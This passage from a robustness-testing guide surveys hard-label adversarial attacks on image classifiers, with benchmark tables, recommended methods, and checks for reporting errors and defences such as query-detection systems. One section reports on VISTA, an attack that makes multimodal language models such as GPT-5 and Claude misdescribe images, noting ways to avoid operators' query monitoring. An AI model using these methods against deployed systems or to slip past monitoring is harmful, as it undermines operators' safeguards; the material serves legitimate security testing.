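A surrogate can also help throughout the search. Prior-OPT, introduced in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, adds a tilt from the surrogate to the random tilts that Sign-OPT tests:

1. Run a binary search on the surrogate to find where its own boundary lies in the current direction θ. This uses no queries to the target.
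2. At that point, compute the gradient of the surrogate's lead for the correct label over the next-best label. This gives the tilt p that changes the surrogate's distance to its boundary fastest.
3. Draw random tilts at right angles to p and query the target once for each. Combine them into a single tilt v, as Sign-OPT does.
4. Tilt θ slightly along p and then along v, and use binary searches on the target to measure how much each changes the distance to the boundary.

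With g(θ) for that distance and σ for the size of the tilt, the estimated slope is:

(g(θ + σp) − g(θ)) / σ × p + (g(θ + σv) − g(θ)) / σ × v

The attack then moves θ in the opposite direction. The target's outputs determine how much influence the surrogate has. Suppose the current distance is 20, and the same small tilt shortens it to 19.9 along the surrogate's direction p and to 19.98 along the random direction v. The attack then gives p five times the weight of v. If tilting along p had lengthened the distance to 20.1, the attack would move the other way along p. If it had made no difference, p would get no weight.

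Even a poor surrogate can be worth many queries. Let a be the cosine of the angle between p and the true slope, d the number of dimensions and q the number of tilts, including p. The expected squared cosine of Prior-OPT's estimate is:

a² + (1 − a²) × (1 + 2(q − 2)/π) / (d − 1)

On a 224 × 224 colour image, the estimate from 200 random tilts typically has a cosine of 0.029 with the true direction. Replacing one of those tilts with a surrogate's tilt that has a cosine of 0.1 (about 84 degrees from the true direction) raises the typical cosine to 0.104. Random tilts alone would need about 2,600 queries to match that.

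Measuring the weights takes extra binary searches. Prior-Sign-OPT, a version that needs fewer queries, gives every tilt the same weight and uses the target only to decide its sign. Equal weighting makes poor use of a good surrogate. On a 32 × 32 image with 200 tilts, a surrogate whose tilt was exactly right would give an estimate with a cosine of 0.07, compared with 0.20 for Sign-OPT without a surrogate, because the 199 random tilts would outweigh it.

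*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) introduces SQBA, which uses a simpler rule. SQBA follows the surrogate's gradients alone until its steps become very small, then switches to HopSkipJump's method of estimating the normal vector from noisy copies of the image. It gets several candidate directions by computing the surrogate's gradient at different points between the benign input and a transferred example. It picks the direction that brings the image closest to the benign input while the target model still mislabels it.

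Park and colleagues report that their attack has about five times the success rate of rival attacks at small budgets such as 100 and 250 queries. They compared it with HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT, the Boundary Attack and a version of the Boundary Attack that uses a surrogate, but not with the Triangle Attack or SurFree. Most of the rivals they tested are weak at such budgets.

### How much surrogates help

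PARS-OPT combines Prior-OPT's use of surrogates with ARS-OPT's momentum. Xu and colleagues presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026 and tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives mean ℓ2 norms for untargeted attacks. In the attacks on Inception-v4, the first surrogate was Inception-ResNet-v2 and the second was Xception. In the attacks on Swin Transformer, the first was ResNet-50 and the second was ConViT, a transformer with some features of a convolutional network.

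| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARS-OPT, full image space | None | 46.6 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| ARS-OPT, reduced subspace | None | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
| CGBA-H | None | 15.1 | 4.1 | 29.2 | 7.8 |
| PARS-OPT | One | 14.0 | 3.8 | 29.3 | 5.0 |
| PARS-OPT | Two | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

On Inception-v4 at 2,000 queries, using two surrogates cut the mean norm from 46.6 to 9.9. This comparison isolates the effect of the surrogates, but a tester would gain less in practice because CGBA-H reached 15.1 with no surrogate. PARS-OPT's norm was about a third lower than that. By 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT in the subspace had almost matched PARS-OPT.

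The Swin results show that a poorly matched surrogate can make an attack less effective. With only ResNet-50 as a surrogate, PARS-OPT did no better than CGBA-H at 2,000 queries, and it did worse than ARS-OPT in the subspace. Adding ConViT reduced the norm from 29.3 to 12.7. Xu and colleagues didn't test ConViT alone on Swin, so the improvement could come from a better match or from having two surrogates.

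Tests on CLIP, an image encoder used here as a classifier, suggest that a surrogate model helps and that two work better than one. At an RMSE threshold of 0.032 and 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT succeeded on 30.7% of images without a surrogate. PARS-OPT succeeded on 65.8% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 69.1% with ConViT and 78.8% with both. The comparison doesn't include a search in a subspace, which might have narrowed the gap between attacks with and without a surrogate.

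The earlier Prior-OPT test varied the number of surrogates. These are mean ℓ2 norms after 2,000 queries, with Sign-OPT in the first row and ResNet-50 as the first surrogate for every target:

| Surrogates | ResNet-101 | Swin Transformer | GC ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 53.4 | 35.8 |
| One | 7.1 | 39.4 | 29.1 |
| Two | 6.5 | 18.0 | 16.2 |
| Five | 5.4 | 12.1 | 10.4 |

On ResNet-101, one surrogate from the same family produced most of the improvement. For the two transformers, adding ConViT as a second surrogate brought the largest improvement. A tester who doesn't know the target's architecture should therefore use at least one convolutional network and one transformer. On defended models, Prior-OPT did best with two adversarially trained surrogates.

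Starting from a transferred example helps mainly early in the attack. After 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with one surrogate reached a mean perturbation norm of 12.2 from a transferred example, compared with 18.1 from a random start. After 10,000 queries, the random start was slightly better, with a norm of 4.0 against 4.5.

The same paper compares the Triangle Attack with attacks that use surrogates, again after 2,000 queries:

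| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Attack | None | 25.9 | 12.1 |
| SQBA | One | 19.0 | 14.0 |
| Prior-OPT | One | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| Prior-OPT | Two | 13.4 | 11.3 |

The attacks with a single surrogate used Inception-ResNet-v2 against Inception-v4 and ResNet-50 against ViT. On ViT, where the surrogate was a poor match, the Triangle Attack did better than both of these attacks and almost as well as Prior-OPT with two surrogates. On Inception-v4, where the surrogate was more closely related to the target, the Triangle Attack came last. A tester with about 2,000 queries and only a doubtful surrogate may therefore do better without the surrogate.

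BlackboxBench gives broader support for combining the two approaches. Zheng and colleagues compared 13 label-only attacks in targeted and untargeted tests with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ thresholds. CISA, which uses a surrogate to estimate gradients, had the highest success rate and the lowest average query count in all four settings. Surrogate-assisted attacks also performed best when the target returned scores.

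The 13 attacks include the Triangle Attack but not SurFree, CGBA or ARS-OPT, so CISA's lead doesn't show that using a surrogate works better than the best current search without one. The tests of Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT left out CISA, so it's hard to say which surrogate-guided attack is best.

### When a surrogate holds back a targeted search

Surrogates help less in targeted attacks. A direction that leads to "bee-eater" on the target model may lead to another class on the surrogate, or leave the label unchanged. Prior-OPT therefore has to use a new target class for the surrogate before it can compute a gradient, and that gradient may come from a boundary shaped quite differently from the target model's.

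Xu and colleagues' targeted results on Inception-v4 show the effect. The table gives mean ℓ2 norms:

| Attack | 2,000 queries | 4,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 43.9 | 28.2 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 12.3 |
| ARS-OPT, reduced subspace | 59.2 | 37.5 | 19.6 | 15.4 | 7.4 |

The attack with surrogates was clearly ahead up to about 6,000 queries. The two attacks were level at 8,000, and by 20,000 the attack without surrogates had a 40% smaller mean perturbation norm. On Swin Transformer, the attack without surrogates was ahead at every budget from 2,000 queries up.

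Combining surrogates with the subspace didn't solve the problem. On Inception-v4, the combination with two surrogates reached 8.3 after 20,000 targeted queries, still worse than the 7.4 reached without surrogates. In untargeted attacks with 2,000 queries, it reached 20.5, much worse than the 9.9 for PARS-OPT in the full space. A tester therefore can't assume that combining two techniques that each improve a search will improve it further.

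### Models that answer in words

In an October 2026 study, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured what queries to the target add to a transfer attack on multimodal language models. Their attack, VISTA, sends a model 121 queries to find the parts of a picture that matter most, with three questions about each of 40 partly covered versions and one about the uncovered picture. It builds the perturbation on eight open image encoders.

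They ran VISTA on 100 pairs of pictures, once with the open model Qwen3-VL answering the questions and once with the target itself answering them:

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, open model answers | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| Success, target answers | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| Cost of querying the target, per image | $0.15 | $0.21 | $0.21 |

Querying the target for 200 images would take 24,200 queries and cost $31 to $43. The expense is minor, but the gain over the open model is only 4 to 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance with 100 pairs. The open model is therefore a sensible default, especially if the operator limits or monitors queries. With the open model, VISTA took 6.4 minutes per image, or about 21 hours for 200 images. Stopping early roughly halved the time and lowered the success rate by one percentage point.

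Increasing the number of queries from 61 to 121 raised the success rate on Claude from 59% to 70%, but 361 queries raised it only to 71%.

The study also compares VISTA with AttackVLM, which refines a transferred image by querying the target and estimating a gradient from its answers. With 121 queries each, VISTA succeeded on 97%, 85% and 70% of pairs against the three models, and AttackVLM succeeded on at most 1%. This comparison is poor evidence of how much queries help, because the two attacks also use different surrogates. AttackVLM used a single encoder, and its success rate stayed at or below 3% even with 800 queries per image. M-Attack, which used several encoders and sent no queries before the final test, reached 96% on GPT-5.

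Identifying which parts of the picture to change mattered much more on Claude than on GPT-5. Without that step, VISTA's success rate fell from 70% to 19% on Claude and from 97% to 91% on GPT-5. But the open model provided most of the benefit without any queries to Claude.

Because the models answer in words, the success rates depend on how a judge scores the answers. VISTA's judge, GPTScore, rates how closely the description of the altered picture matches the description of the picture the attacker wants the model to see. The success rates above count a score of at least 0.3 as a success. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 reduces them from 97% to 69% on GPT-5, from 85% to 59% on Gemini and from 70% to 31% on Claude. At 0.7, they are 45%, 40% and 11%.

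The judge seems reasonably reliable at the lower cut-off. It agreed with the majority verdict of three people on 93.7% of 300 answers. But a score of 0.3 can reflect a loose resemblance. Only 22% of GPT-5's answers and 13% of Claude's matched all three keywords chosen for the second picture. A tester should report success at several cut-offs and show some of the answers.

The need for a judge also makes label-only searches harder to use. The tester can convert each answer to a yes-or-no label, but the boundary then depends on the judge, and one wrong verdict can send a binary search to the wrong half of the interval. If each verdict had an independent 6% chance of being wrong, a search of 20 queries would have about a 71% chance of at least one error. Errors are probably more common near the cut-off, where a binary search spends most of its queries. Repeating each query and taking the majority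 verdict would help but multiply the number of queries.

### Recommended methods for typical tests

The query numbers in this table are rough guides. The Triangle Attack appears in only one row because other attacks overtake it at larger budgets.

| Situation | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| No queries before the final submission | Transfer from several surrogates of different kinds, including an adversarially trained one |
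| Untargeted, about 50 queries, loose ℓ∞ threshold | Transfer first if a surrogate is available, then the frequency-pattern attack |
| Untargeted, 100 to 250 queries, similar surrogate | Transfer first, then SQBA |
| Untargeted, about 1,000 queries, ℓ2 threshold, no good surrogate | Triangle Attack or CGBA-H |
| Untargeted, about 2,000 queries, two or more varied surrogates | PARS-OPT |
| Untargeted, 5,000 queries or more, smallest possible ℓ2 norm | CGBA or ARS-OPT in a subspace; PARS-OPT if good surrogates are available |
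| Targeted, up to 5,000 queries, ℓ∞ threshold, no surrogate | GuidedRay with at least three pictures of the target class, preferably more |
| Targeted, a few thousand queries, ℓ2 threshold, similar surrogates | PARS-OPT, with ARS-OPT in a subspace as a check |
| Targeted, 10,000 queries or more, ℓ2 threshold | ARS-OPT in a subspace, without surrogates |
| Unusual images and no suitable surrogate | A label-only search chosen by budget and norm from the rows above |
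| Multimodal model that answers in words | Transfer guided by an open model, then one query per image and a judge with several cut-offs |

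## Checking whether a robustness result can be trusted

When a label-only attack fails, either the model is robust or the search missed adversarial examples that exist. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks, reports a case of the second kind. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of images, while attacks that used the full scores succeeded on almost every image.

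A failed attack does not establish a minimum distance between the image and the decision boundary, so a tester needs other evidence that the model is robust.

### Checks after a failed attack

The first step is to check that the attack works by running the same code on an ordinary public network with published results. The next is to loosen the threshold on the model under test. At an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.5, an untargeted attack can turn almost any picture into plain grey, so an attack that still fails there probably has a bug.

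The next check is to double the query budget. If the typical perturbation keeps shrinking, the first budget was too small. If it stops shrinking, the search has stalled, but the model may still be fragile. On ResNet-50, the Triangle Attack's median perturbation fell by only 6% between 10,000 and 20,000 queries, yet the CGBA attack found perturbations an eighth as long on the same network.

A second attack from a different family can reveal that the first has stalled. Suya and colleagues note that attacks which estimate gradients tend to do better at minimising the perturbation, while random searches tend to do better at a fixed threshold, especially in the ℓ∞ norm. Zheng and colleagues provide 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks in one codebase, which makes it easier to try both kinds. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine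 Learning Systems*, found that good attack settings usually shortened the perturbation by a factor of about 1.5, and in one case by a factor of 15.

Transferred examples can test robustness without a search of the target. The tester shouldn't stop building them as soon as they fool the surrogate. In targeted tests by Suya and colleagues, examples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising long afterwards. One attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% with a longer run. Against an adversarially trained network, however, success peaked after about ten steps. Submitting examples from several run lengths is therefore worthwhile, with each submission counted as a query.

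If the tester owns the model, a gradient-based attack is usually the most informative check. If it finds much smaller perturbations than the label-only attack did, the label-only search failed. If the label-only attack found the smaller ones, something is probably masking the gradients, as in defensive distillation. The gradient calculation must include any processing of the image before it reaches the network. If the model adds random noise, the tester should average the gradient over several runs.

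The evaluation should use the smallest perturbation that any of these attacks found for each image, because two attacks that each succeed on half the images may together succeed on anywhere from 50% to 100% of them.

### Resizing, cropping and compression

Most services alter an uploaded picture before classifying it. An attack that doesn't account for this wastes queries and perturbation on details that never reach the classifier.

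Sitawarin and colleagues measured the effect by running untargeted HopSkipJump attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with and without knowledge of the preprocessing. The table gives the mean ℓ2 norm of the perturbation to the uploaded image.

| Step before the classifier | Ordinary attack | Attack adapted to the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | n/a |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
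| Resize from 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

JPEG compression appears to make the system about 2.5 times as robust when tested with the ordinary attack, but the adapted attack shows that the system is easier to fool than the network without compression.

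Nearest-pixel resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels in each direction keeps about one pixel in 21. The ordinary attack also changes the discarded pixels, which is wasted effort and multiplies the ℓ2 norm by about √21, or 4.6. That accounts for the whole increase from 3.6 to 16.5.

The choice of measure can hide this. Both norms convert to an RMSE of 0.0093 because the larger image has 21 times as many values. A tester who uses RMSE would conclude that resizing makes no difference, but the adapted attack needs an RMSE of only 0.0021.

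Unknown preprocessing is a likely cause if the ℓ2 norm grows with the size of the uploaded image, or if large changes near the image's edges never affect the label. The simplest remedy is to ask the operator for the exact steps and adapt the attack to them. For cropping and resizing, the adapted attack searches at the network's own input size and then converts the result back to the upload size.

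A tester acting as an outsider may have to infer the preprocessing steps from queries. Sitawarin and colleagues did this with about 50 queries for common resizing settings and 632 for a much wider range. The tester does this once per service, so in a test on 200 images, 632 queries add about three per image.

"Preprocessors Matter!" concludes that getting the preprocessing right matters more than choosing a stronger attack. Its results support this for resizing, where even the weakest attack adapted to the preprocessing beat the best ordinary one. For cropping, however, ordinary HopSkipJump found smaller perturbations (norm 4.2) than the adapted Boundary Attack (4.6). Adapting also helped less when a service combined several preprocessing steps. With resizing, cropping and 8-bit rounding together, it reduced the perturbation norm in targeted attacks only from 122 to 98.

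### Rounding to 8 bits

Ordinary image files store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest change is 1/255. Many attacks use finer values, and saving the image rounds them. A change of 0.4 levels disappears, and a change of 0.6 becomes a full level.

If the benign image came from an 8-bit file, rounding the adversarial image back to 8 bits removes any perturbation that changes every value by less than half a level. On a 224 × 224 colour image, such a perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.76. CGBA's median norm on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries was 0.59, so rounding could erase a typical result if its changes were evenly spread. Real perturbations are uneven and would partly survive, but the label may still change back.

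Rounding pixel values can make a model look more fragile or more robust than it is. If the tester attacks the network directly and never saves the images, some successful images may have pixel values that an ordinary image file can't store, so the model looks too fragile. If the service rounds the images it receives, two different queries may reach the classifier as the same picture, which can stall the search and make the model look too robust. Testers can avoid both errors by rounding every image before querying it, then reloading the final file, measuring its perturbation and checking its label again.

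### When the same image gets different labels

Some systems add random noise to their inputs or answers, which can cause errors in a binary search. Suppose the noise has an independent 5% chance of flipping each answer between correct and wrong. All ten answers in a ten-step search are then true with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of searches contain at least one error.

Suppose a binary search runs along a line of length 40 from the benign input to a misclassified image, and the decision boundary is at 13. The first query, at 20, should return a wrong label. If a label flip makes that point look correctly classified, the search moves to the outer half, between 20 and 40. The classifier misclassifies every point there, so without further flips the search converges on 20 and overstates the distance to the boundary by more than half.

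The opposite error creates a false success. If the first answer is right but the second query, at 10, returns a wrong label, the search moves inwards and ends at 10. It reports an adversarial example there, although the classifier normally labels that image correctly.

Repeating each query and taking the majority answer reduces the risk:

| Answers per step | Total queries | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of at least one error in ten steps |
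|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 5 | 50 | 0.1% | 1% |

Running the search once and then querying both ends of the final interval five times each takes fewer queries, 20 in total. The outer end should usually get a wrong label and the inner end the correct one. In both examples above, the two ends would get the same label, which would reveal the error.

Random flips affect normal-vector estimates less because each estimate averages many answers. A flip rate of p multiplies the useful part of the average by 1 − 2p. At 5% that factor is 0.9, so the attack needs about 1/0.9², or 1.23, times as many queries for an equally good estimate.

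Sending the same image repeatedly can reveal randomness in a classifier's labels. If the label flips on 5% of queries, 60 repeats have a 95% chance of showing at least one flip. The test should include an image near the decision boundary, because noise added to the input changes the label most often there. If labels vary, the evaluation needs a threshold, set in advance, for how often an image must get a wrong label to count as a success. A single wrong answer isn't enough, since at a 5% flip rate the unmodified image would meet that standard after 20 queries on average.

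### Labels that don't match the benchmark

A service may return "cat" where ImageNet has "tiger cat", or return several labels at once. A program that requires an exact text match would count the unaltered picture as misclassified and the attack as a success. A targeted test can overstate robustness if the service has no label for the target class, because the attack then can't succeed however fragile the model is.

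Sending every benign image to the service before the attack reveals both problems. The tester can then list the acceptable answers for each image, remove images the service already gets wrong, and choose target classes from the labels it returns.

### What defences do to a label-only test

Adversarial training changes the decision boundary, so a label-only attack can measure its effect. Liu and colleagues' attack, for example, succeeded about half as often against an adversarially trained ImageNet model as against an ordinary ResNet-50.

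Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026, *Dashed Line Defense*). The attack success rate doesn't reflect this loss because testers attack only images that the model classifies correctly. If a model is 80% accurate and the attack succeeds on 50% of the images it classifies correctly, it still classifies 40% of all images correctly under attack. For a model with 60% accuracy and a 30% attack success rate, the figure is 42%. The two models are almost equally accurate under attack, although their attack success rates differ by 20 points.

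In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add Gaussian noise to the input of every query. They show that the effect depends on the size of this noise relative to the attack's test steps. If the noise is much larger than the steps, the label depends mostly on the noise, and the attacker learns little about the effect of each step.

Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier findings that adding a little noise to the input hinders every label-only attack then known, but that defences that process the input largely fail against white-box attacks. A low label-only success rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness when the model adds noise to its input. The noise can also lower accuracy on unaltered images. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that attackers can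 average over randomness or use more queries.

In the earlier example of a cat picture, "tiger cat" led "bus" by 0.41, and a helpful nudge cut the lead by 0.01. If the service adds random noise of up to 0.05 to each score, a score-based attacker can't tell whether the nudge helped. The label is still "tiger cat", so a label-only attacker gets the same answers as before.

Some defences mislead the attacker without randomness. Chen et al. (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, introduced AAA, which alters the scores after classification. One version replaces the true lead L with:

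2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L

Here τ is a fixed interval width and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 0.1, a true lead of 0.41 is reported as 0.49, and 0.40 as 0.50. The top label never changes, but the reported lead rises as the true lead falls, so the attacker rejects a useful small change to the image.

On CIFAR-10, AAA kept accuracy at 80.6% under a score-based attack with 2,500 queries, compared with 67.4% for adversarial training. AAA leaves the decision boundary where it was, so that advantage doesn't show that the boundary is further away. Fu and colleagues found that an attack adapted to a later version of AAA reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%. They say that their own defence, which also changes only the scores, "neither helps nor harms" against label-only attacks.

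Brendel and colleagues argued in 2017 that label-only attacks are harder to stop with simple defences. A label-only attack is therefore a good check on a service that performs well against score-based attacks.

### Detecting long runs of similar queries

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, try to detect the search instead of changing the model. Their stateful defence relies on the fact that ordinary users rarely send nearly identical images. It gives each image a short fingerprint and looks for close matches among earlier ones:

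1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Split the image into many short, overlapping runs of values and compute a hash, a scrambled code, for each run.
3. Keep 50 of the hashes as the fingerprint.
4. Flag the query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of a single earlier image.

The defence compares queries across the whole service, so switching accounts doesn't reset it. The table gives the results of targeted tests for label-only attacks, including the label-only version of NES, which estimates gradients.

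| Attack | CIFAR-10, queries flagged | CIFAR-10, queries before detection | ImageNet, queries flagged | ImageNet, queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 96.4% | 6 | 98.3% | 7 |
| NES | 98.4% | 2 | 95.2% | 6 |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 28 | 94.9% | 48 |

When the service rejected flagged queries, none of these attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. An older detector flagged under 2% of HopSkipJump's queries on CIFAR-10, and the attack still succeeded every time.

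Fewer than 0.1% of benign test images triggered a false alarm. At a rate of 0.1%, a service with a million queries a day would have 1,000 false alarms daily, and the rate could be higher where honest users send similar pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* gives the example of stills from a security camera. The paper's own detector also checks whether the scores follow a pattern over time. It reports detection rates of up to 100% with at most 6% false alarms, compared with 42% for an existing detector. Later attacks have evaded Blacklight.

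Detection can stop an attack without making the model more robust. If the operator agrees, testers can run the attack once with the detector off and once with it on. A result such as "blocked after seven queries" measures the service's monitoring, and someone who obtains an adversarial example another way may still fool the classifier.

### Errors in reporting

Some papers leave the queries used to find the starting point out of the query count, as the Triangle Attack's pseudo-code does. The count should also include queries used to tune the attack or identify the preprocessing, though a tester can divide these across all the images attacked.

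**Averages over successes only.** These can make an attack that succeeds only on easy images look fast.

**Weak or missing baselines.** The comparison between TARL and the Triangle Attack doesn't include a run of the Triangle Attack with 500 queries. Suya and colleagues describe another unfair comparison, where only the new attack uses surrogate models. ODS-RGF, a score-based attack, used four surrogates and averaged 1,242 queries, while the older Square Attack used none and averaged 2,317. When they let the Square Attack try transferred examples first and search only where those failed, its average dropped to 117 queries and its success rate was 100%, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF.

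The comparison should also include attacks that use less information than the target returns. In another test by Suya and colleagues, the target returned its top label with a confidence score, and a label-only attack mostly did better than two attacks that used the score.

Success rates can't be used to rank attacks if they were measured at different thresholds or if they all approach 100%. Suya and colleagues recommend that tests include targeted attacks, tight thresholds and adversarially trained models. In one of their transfer tests, halving the ℓ∞ threshold to 8/255 brought some success rates below 60%.

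**Ambiguous abbreviations.** "TA" means Triangle Attack in Wang and colleagues' paper but Tangent Attack, a separate method from 2021, in Xu and colleagues' tables. Xu and colleagues cite the Triangle Attack but don't test it. Their "TA" produces perturbations with a mean ℓ2 norm of 42.2 on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries in the untargeted setting. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* reports 25.9 for the Triangle Attack on the same network with the same budget. A reader who confuses the two would think the Triangle Attack much weaker than it is.

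### Checklist for reading a robustness test

1. Did the tester attack the bare network or the complete service? Look for the upload size, the preprocessing steps and the file format.
2. Does the report give accuracy on unaltered images, and results for random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbations?
3. Did the tester check the labels of the final saved files, with repeated queries if the answers vary?
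4. Did the perturbation stop shrinking before the budget ran out, and did a second family of attack give a similar result?
5. Did the tester try transferred examples and, on a model they own, gradients? If not, a low success rate is only weak evidence of robustness.
6. Did a detector, rate limit or account ban end any of the runs? Those runs say little about the decision boundary.
7. Does the query count include the starting point, the tuning and the failed runs?
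8. Did all the attacks have the same images, threshold, budget and access to surrogates?
9. Are there enough images to support the claimed difference, and did the tester choose them before seeing the results?
10. Does the report give each attack's full name, code version and settings? Without them, nobody can repeat the test.
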